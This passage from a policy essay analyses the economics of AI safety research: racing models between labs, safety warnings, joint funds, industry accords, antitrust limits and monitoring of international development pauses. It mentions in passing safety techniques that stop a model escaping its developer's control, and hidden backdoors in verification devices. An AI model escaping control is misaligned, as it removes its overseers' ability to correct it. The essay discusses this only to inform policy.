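A binding limit on speed would preserve the whole safety gain without having to slow any lab down. The column for risk at unchanged speed shows the effect of capping the labs at their current speed. If safety research became twice as productive, this cap would lower the risk from 44% to 32%. At the baseline it would do nothing, because the labs are already at the limit. The cap therefore becomes more valuable as safety research improves, and companies might accept it more readily than a slowdown.

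The limit has to bind every lab. If one lab cut its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule at the same level. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, because each could gain by speeding up again. (The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls but sets no limit on speed.)

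A smaller prize would also slow the race. If the prize were a quarter of what the labs have at stake instead of half, they would put 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 49%.

In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up computing power for safety research when a regulator can control how a lab divides it. If customers give it up and capability research keeps its share, the lab cannot speed up. Spending the extra safety budget early then lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, while customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Such a rule is harder to set in advance if safety work also makes models more capable, because regulators would then not know how much would have to be given up.

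### When faster safety progress slows the race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about faster safety research. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety knowledge can handle, rises at a speed g that the firms can't affect. This assumption fits research that an outside programme pays for and publishes. There is no risk at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at rate λ.

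A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If λ is constant above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain the safe pace, and they race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain the safe pace, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium.

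The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing. When both firms speed up together, each gains only α − β from the extra progress, because its rival's progress offsets part of the benefit. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses the full α, so it will slow down only if the danger is larger.

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the firms race. If safety advances at 0.8 of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The safe pace then becomes sustainable because firms that stay at the threshold progress almost as fast as firms that race.

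Gan's model has no perfectly safe level to stay at, which explains much of the disagreement. The kind of research also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research that raises the threshold faster favours caution, but research that makes exceeding it less dangerous favours racing. Suppose g is 0.5 and a new way of containing failures cuts λ from 1.2 to 0.4. Before the improvement, the firms could keep to the safe pace and face no risk. Afterwards they race, and the danger continues for as long as they do, so the improvement has made the world less safe.

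Faster safety research isn't always enough to stop a race, either. If the danger grows in proportion to how far the firms exceed the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes restraint harder still, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

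### More competitors and more speed

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) described how companies might keep cutting safety work until winning the race was barely worth it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. They found that above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects the technology to leave it worse off.

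An example with made-up numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a company gains 100 if it wins the race and loses 200 if there is a catastrophe, whether or not it takes part. If it stays out, its rival races alone with a 40% chance of catastrophe, so the company expects to lose 80. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 50%, but the company has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, so it expects to lose only 75. It therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

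In this example, a catastrophe that cost 1,000 would keep the company out, because joining adds ten percentage points of risk. If joining added no risk, the company would face the same danger either way, so it would join however terrible the catastrophe was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes on similar grounds that even an existential threat need not deter a race. It proposes liability for the company responsible and a rule that shares the prize. Whether warnings about the size of the danger can slow developers therefore depends on whether each believes its own restraint would reduce the risk.

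Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume a fixed pool of resources that the firms divide. With more firms, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety. Gan instead gives every new lab its own computing power and gets a similar result. The risk in this model is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the research, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, and one firm that credibly commits to caution should lead the others to slow down. Gan, however, finds that when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth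 more than three times what each lab would have without it. Otherwise, they speed up.

### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online in a simulated race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end won 100 points. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

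Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%. The payoffs help explain this. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player is unsafe once while the other stays safe, the unsafe player has a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. The other player then has a reason to do the same.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. The odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high after the rival had made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just been safe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed.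 Neither participants' general willingness to take risks nor raising the maximum from 60% to 90% predicted their choices.

The added 10% condition is the closest the experiment comes to testing risk compensation. According to most of the statistics, players chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the danger was this low, although one chart's caption gives the opposite result. Unlike in Gan's setting, an accident hurt only the player who caused it. People might take more risk if others shared the damage.

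In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI models played the same game, also in groups of more than two companies. They tended towards extreme strategies and varied less than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

### Warnings that tell rivals what is possible

Sharing a safety finding can also reveal how far a company has progressed. By announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic alerted defenders to the need to act but also showed competitors that such a model was possible. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". There is no public evidence that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but companies do react to such news. OpenAI has reported starting a project on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

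*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the choice facing a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can prepare. Its rival also learns that the danger is real, which is a reason for caution, and that the lab is probably advanced, which is a reason to hurry. In the model, advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival tries to catch up.

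In Ding's main example, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points by improving defence, and a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as rivals speed up after fewer than three quarters of them. The table shows what happens as the lab's total return from reporting rises. The last row adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it lowers the chance of an accident by only 2 points.

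| | Advanced labs that report | Other labs that report | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in overall accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Return of 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Return of 4, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.16 |

The larger reward brings in more warnings but makes the world slightly less safe. A fund that paid companies for each published warning could make this mistake while its records showed only success. Small rewards can still help, and with no reward at all, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in the model. This is because a lab that loses when rivals chase it, and warns only to prevent an accident, wouldn't publish a warning if the chase added more risk than the warning removed.

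The confidential channel does much better because advanced labs can use it without alerting their rivals. So it may be wise to share some findings first with the people who can act on them, even if those findings aren't public goods for a while.

Publishing everything might have the opposite effect to publishing a hint. In Gan's model, if all labs immediately published their capability findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold some research, which brings back the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also use what these companies publish.

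### Safety that customers pay for

Competition can improve safety when accidents reduce sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise the industry's total profit.

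The provider is more likely to spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of that benefit. Suppose it charges subscriptions that capture half of the benefit, and that quadrupling its safety data doubles the benefit. While the agencies are also doing their own safety work, the provider will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't make a joint offer because each negotiates its own fee.

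Free safety work from the provider also leads the agencies to do less of their own. If an agency wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, the agency adds 60. If the provider supplies 70 instead, the agency adds only 30, and its customers are no safer. They benefit only once the provider supplies more than 100. A minimum standard above 100 would raise the total, but a very strict one could lead the agencies to stop using the model.

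Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors but not to rare catastrophes, where, as Trout argued, safety research gives a company little market advantage.

A safety method that helped sales enough could remove most of the pressure to race. With Gan's figures, a month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. If a month of extra safety work made the product attractive enough to improve the odds by the same amount, the delay would leave the lab's odds unchanged. Its hurdle for accepting the delay would fall from 8.3% to 0.75%. A technique that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files might help sales that much, but one that only prevents a model from escaping its developer's control probably wouldn't. Researchers who want companies to adopt the second kind should look for a version that does both.

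## Arrangements for paying for safety research together

Arrangements for sharing the cost of AI safety research range from building a joint laboratory to agreeing on a list of research questions. The table compares the main ones that governments and companies have proposed or started.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the work | Who receives the results | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International laboratory (proposed) | Governments, possibly with companies and charities | One central staff | Everyone, except that members could own commercial by-products | Best-shot |
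| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Many separate teams | Anyone who reads the published work | Better-shot, with several attempts |
| Singapore Consensus | Each funder pays for its own projects | Whomever each funder chooses | Anyone who reads the published work | Summation |
| White House Accord | Each company pays for its own precautions | Company staff and auditors | Mostly the company itself | Weaker-link |
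| Planned standards body | Not announced, but presumably its members | Its own staff and outside testers | The developers it covers | Weaker-link |

### A single international laboratory

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for a joint laboratory, the AI Safety Project. They based it on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor. The Project would have its own engineers, a large amount of computing power, and access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Ho and colleagues gave the standard economic argument that safety is a public good and may be underfunded by default.

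They expected a few governments and companies already worried about the risks to start the Project, and wanted membership to become broad later so that developers around the world would recognise and use its research. To attract members, they suggested publishing the safety findings but letting members own, or license cheaply, any other commercially valuable inventions. This would reduce free riding. In the earlier example, C got its safety research for free and had no reason to pay. If a licence were worth 0.5 to C and only members could have it, C would pay up to 0.5 to join. But a commercially valuable invention from an AI laboratory may well be one that makes models more capable, which is the kind rival governments least want to share.

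Ho and colleagues saw two other obstacles. The Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they can see the systems up close and correct mistakes early. Joint appointments would help with this. Companies might also refuse access to their models, since a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Some research avoids this problem, because outsiders can develop many tests through the interface that customers use, and research on a model's internal workings needs the weights but not necessarily those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues still left open whether a joint laboratory would be the best way to make technical progress.

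Later arrangements have been more modest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British and American safety institutes have tested models together, and that a wider network of such institutes has run a pilot testing exercise. It also discusses an international computing cluster for safety research, which would pool money for the most expensive input and leave the research to separate teams. That would suit work that requires large, indivisible investments in equipment but benefits from a variety of ideas.

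### Funds with several backers

A grant fund can have many payers and many producers. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its early partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the total had reached £27 million, and that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries.

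This design suits research whose success is uncertain, because the world needs only some of the 60 projects to work. Funding many projects gives less protection against failure when more of them rely on the same assumptions. The fund also saves its smaller partners from having to find and judge proposals themselves.

The sums are small. Even if the first 60 projects received the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two but not to run large experiments on frontier models. Jones's calculations suggested that it would often be worth spending one percent of American GDP, which is several thousand times the size of the fund. Some of the money may also replace research that the backers would have paid for anyway.

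*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a similar fund, the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund pays independent researchers to study frontier models, and its initial money came from both companies and philanthropists. Developers may prefer not to learn some things about their own products, so a fund that also receives money from governments or charities can more easily support projects that its corporate backers would rather avoid.

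### A shared agenda without a shared budget

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that May, the second of its kind. Participants agreed on research priorities, but nobody paid into a common budget, and each government or company still decides for itself what to fund. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese universities. They took part as experts, so their signatures don't commit their employers to anything. That is probably one reason such a varied group could agree.

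The contributors compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about safety. They argue that research on managing risks often benefits everyone with little loss of competitive advantage, and that no company or country gains when AI causes an accident.

An agenda is most useful for work where each project adds to the total and funders can avoid duplicating one another. But a list of priorities doesn't divide the work among funders. If ten funders each start with the top topic, they will all support the same one. A published ranking could therefore make duplication worse unless funders also tell each other what they are already paying for. A public register of current projects would cost little and provide most of that information.

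### Agreements among companies

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Axios reporter Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

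The Accord covers the use of precautions rather than their discovery, so it addresses the stage where the least careful developers matter most. Its one real strength here is that its signatories include Meta and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Both had lower grades in the Future of Life Institute's index than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An accord among only those three would have been easier to negotiate but would have changed less. However, the companies Open Magazine lists at the meeting are all American, so the Accord leaves out the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. It also has no obvious penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, although the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

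Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, a standards body to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates brokers (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies were already discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). In late September the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's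 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer account in Chinese by 李, relays more of that reporting. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

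American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned AI body would have no such supervisor, and a company that disliked one of its decisions could leave. The three founders also expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. The first round would therefore cover companies that already take more precautions than most.

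Including everyone also has a drawback. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will become a barrier to new competitors, especially open-source ones. An audit that costs $2 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% from one that earns $20 million. A common fund that paid for small developers' audits would remove most of this objection. The founders would also have a selfish reason to contribute, since the fund would be paying for the weakest member's work.

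### Competition law

Companies that want to cooperate on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that US courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

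Joint research will usually come under the rule of reason, so the law is a fairly minor obstacle to pooling discovery and testing. It is a much greater obstacle to mutual restraint. If two companies agree to pause development whenever a model fails a danger test, a court might see an agreement to restrict output. Felstead discusses four ways to arrange such a pause, which come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

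- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. This carries considerable risk.
- Each company makes its own agreement with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails. The risk remains, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies' defence.
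- The government requires the pause by law. Companies that obey don't violate antitrust law.

The companies that could most easily make a binding promise to one another are also the most exposed to a lawsuit for doing so. A legal requirement would constrain them but also protect them from such lawsuits, so a company that sincerely wants a coordinated pause has a reason to ask for regulation.

An arrangement to pay for research can also break competition law. If two companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that they could afford more safety work, a court would probably treat this as price fixing and ignore the motive. They would do better to pay into a shared fund and set their prices separately.

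It is unclear how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is permitted, and general federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors were in force only until 2024. Private parties and state governments can also sue, so a friendly federal administration doesn't remove the risk. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for sharing safety information. Companies that blame antitrust law when they don't share research or test results may have other reasons too.

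### Which research rivals could share

A government may be willing to cooperate with allies but not with a country it regards as a military threat. Bucknall and colleagues examined which areas of technical safety research such rivals could still work on together. They assessed four areas for the risk that cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

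| Area | Advances capabilities | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Creates a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Usually unlikely | Avoidable if the parties check facts they already know | Yes, if inspectors learn about chips or data centres | Yes, through hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by keeping to less sensitive topics | Little, though countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
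| Shared computing and software | Possible | Possible, but hard to do unnoticed | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Methods for evaluating models | Only indirectly | Yes, for some techniques | Depends on the subject | Depends on access to models |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than in other areas. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification can be limited to confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

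Some risks depend on how the partners organise the work. A rival that helps design a verification device could hide a flaw that lets the rival fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Checking the device would then be a summation good, to which small countries could contribute.

These are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues also considered only the risks of cooperation in each area and not the value of the research, so a low-risk area could be one with little left to discover. Protocols score well largely because they contain nothing new, so they do little for discovery, though a good protocol may help adoption.

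Bengio and colleagues count verification among the unsolved research problems. Unlike most research, it also needs both the United States and China to take part. If an American team discovered how to prevent a model from lying, Chinese developers could check for themselves whether the method worked. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to install an American monitoring device in its data centres if only Americans understood it.

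### When safety findings make models more capable

Some of the most useful safety research also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helps models follow people's intentions, which makes them easier to sell. Evaluation can also improve the product, because testers checking whether a model can do something dangerous try to get the best possible performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which is valuable in such tests and also greatly improved performance on many ordinary tasks.

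This overlap gives companies more reason to pay for the research but less reason to share it. If companies already pay for safety work that improves their products, a pooled fund will add more by supporting work that does not. Rivals can also share that work most safely. A fund could therefore give priority to research with little commercial value and lose less than one might expect, provided that developers can be persuaded or required to use the results.

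The overlap varies in degree, so a blanket rule against sharing would do harm. If a method makes all three developers in the earlier examples much safer and one of them slightly more capable, withholding it to deny a rival the small gain would leave everyone exposed to that rival's less safe models. The case for withholding is stronger when the method mainly helps a rival catch up, because sharing it would also leave less time to respond if the rival broke an agreement.

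### Verifying restraint between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this response time affects an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it had been making most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

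During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, therefore, the faster it advances. After two years of compliance, the follower is no closer to the leader, but it could catch up in 5.7 months if it then started cheating.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the rival does find out and restarts its own programme. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating yields

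3.2 − 2.2p

Cheating is no better than complying once p, the chance of being caught, is at least 32%. Fairly light monitoring is enough if inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheat. If they have less time, they must work harder to have the same chance, and each country has to pay more for inspections. No country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Gain from cooperating |
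|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost exceeds the gain shortly before month 19, and the agreement cannot hold after that. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering the cheating, the agreement cannot hold past month 10.9.

Shared research can extend how long the agreement can hold in two ways. If new technology halved the cost of monitoring, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research during the pause, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to both countries, and the agreement could hold until month 25.5. So safety research and restraint support each other here, whereas better safety research led racing companies to go faster.

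Sharing the wrong research has the opposite effect. In a simpler version of Gan's model, where the follower's own research doesn't accelerate, the follower's catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Here G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. With a six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months, δ is about 13%. If a joint project accidentally closed half the gap, the catch-up time would fall to about 8 months, so the countries would start their pause with a third less time to respond.

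Agreements are even harder to reach between countries that are nearly equal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. An agreement becomes possible if monitoring costs half as much.

The dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The model also treats overtaking the leader during the pause as a decisive victory, although in the main scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting. The results also depend on how dangerous a race is. The payoffs above assume that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80% in the scenario that Gan uses for the speed of AI development. At 80%, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after discovering that its rival has cheated, so its threat to restart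 isn't credible, and the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. The model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which may matter more to a military government.

These numbers are less certain than the general point that a verification system good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough two years later, even if nobody has cheated. Governments that want the option of a long pause should start paying for better monitoring before they need it.

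### One well-funded effort or a wide membership

A single country or company can decide quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate who pays, where to put the laboratory or whose nationals to hire. International projects often struggle with these questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. AI moves much faster than fusion, so a comparable delay would make a laboratory's results useless. Ho and colleagues also accept that small groups may have to deal with urgent risks first.

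A small group can also keep secrets more easily. If each member of a joint project has a 1% chance per year of leaking a dangerous finding, the yearly chance of a leak is about 3% with three members and 18% with twenty. Keeping a secret is therefore close to a weakest-link good, even when the research is best-shot. This matters for findings about how to build weapons or break safeguards, but hardly at all for methods the project intends to publish.

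A wide membership brings in more money. In the best-shot example, A alone would pay for 6 units of research, while A, B and C together could pay for the efficient 10. More members can also support more independent attempts, and joint findings may be more credible. When Anthropic reports that a Chinese competitor's model has weak safeguards, readers have to allow for its interest in the result. The same finding from a laboratory with both American and Chinese members would be harder to dismiss.

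The remaining argument for a wide membership, and perhaps the most important, is that it could increase adoption. The earlier model of knowledge and adoption shows how large the increase would have to be. Suppose a single fast laboratory produces methods with a quality of 0.9. Two careful developers use them fully, but the third, which had no part in the research, adopts only a fifth of what it could. The total risk is then 10.0%. If a slower joint laboratory that included the third developer reached a quality of only 0.8 in the same time, it would lower the total risk only if membership raised that developer's adoption from 0.2 to more than 0.46. If bargaining slowed the joint laboratory enough to limit quality to 0.7, adoption would have to rise to more than 0.80.

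A modest loss of quality is therefore worth accepting if membership greatly increases adoption. A much slower joint laboratory would be worthwhile only if membership increased adoption by so much that nobody should assume the effect without evidence.

### Whether members are more likely to use the results

Ho et al. and Bucknall et al. both expect participation to encourage use, because people trust a method more if they helped to develop it and know how it works. Participants can also make sure that the method fits their own systems, which makes it easier to adopt. These arguments are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

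The available examples are mixed. In the pilot exercise by the network of safety institutes, members used testing software from Britain and Singapore. Neither tool was developed through international cooperation, so the other institutes were willing to use tools they had not helped to build. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no part in the research, but the devices were simple to explain and both sides could see the benefit. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, also follow its standards because they consider them to be in their own interest.

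There is some evidence on the other side. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations promoted certain international telecommunications standards and China then required foreign companies to follow them. The participants did use the standards they had helped to write, but those standards favoured them. It is therefore unclear whether taking part made them more willing to use the standards or they took part because they already wanted them.

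The same difficulty would affect any simple comparison of members and outsiders. If four out of five members of a research programme adopted its method and only one out of five outsiders did, membership might still have had no effect, because careful companies may have been more likely to join. Checking whether a reluctant company changed its behaviour after joining would be more informative.

The examples suggest that a seat matters little when a method is easy to check and clearly benefits the user. It probably matters more for verification devices, which a country has to trust but can't easily inspect, and for standards, which members can adapt to their own circumstances. For a precaution that slows a product down, a seat helps a company understand the precaution better but gives it no new reason to adopt it.

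A fund could test this at low cost. It could offer places on its advisory panels to a random selection of interested companies, and later compare how many companies with and without an offer used the research. There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, but many companies build products on open-weight models and must also decide which safeguards to install.
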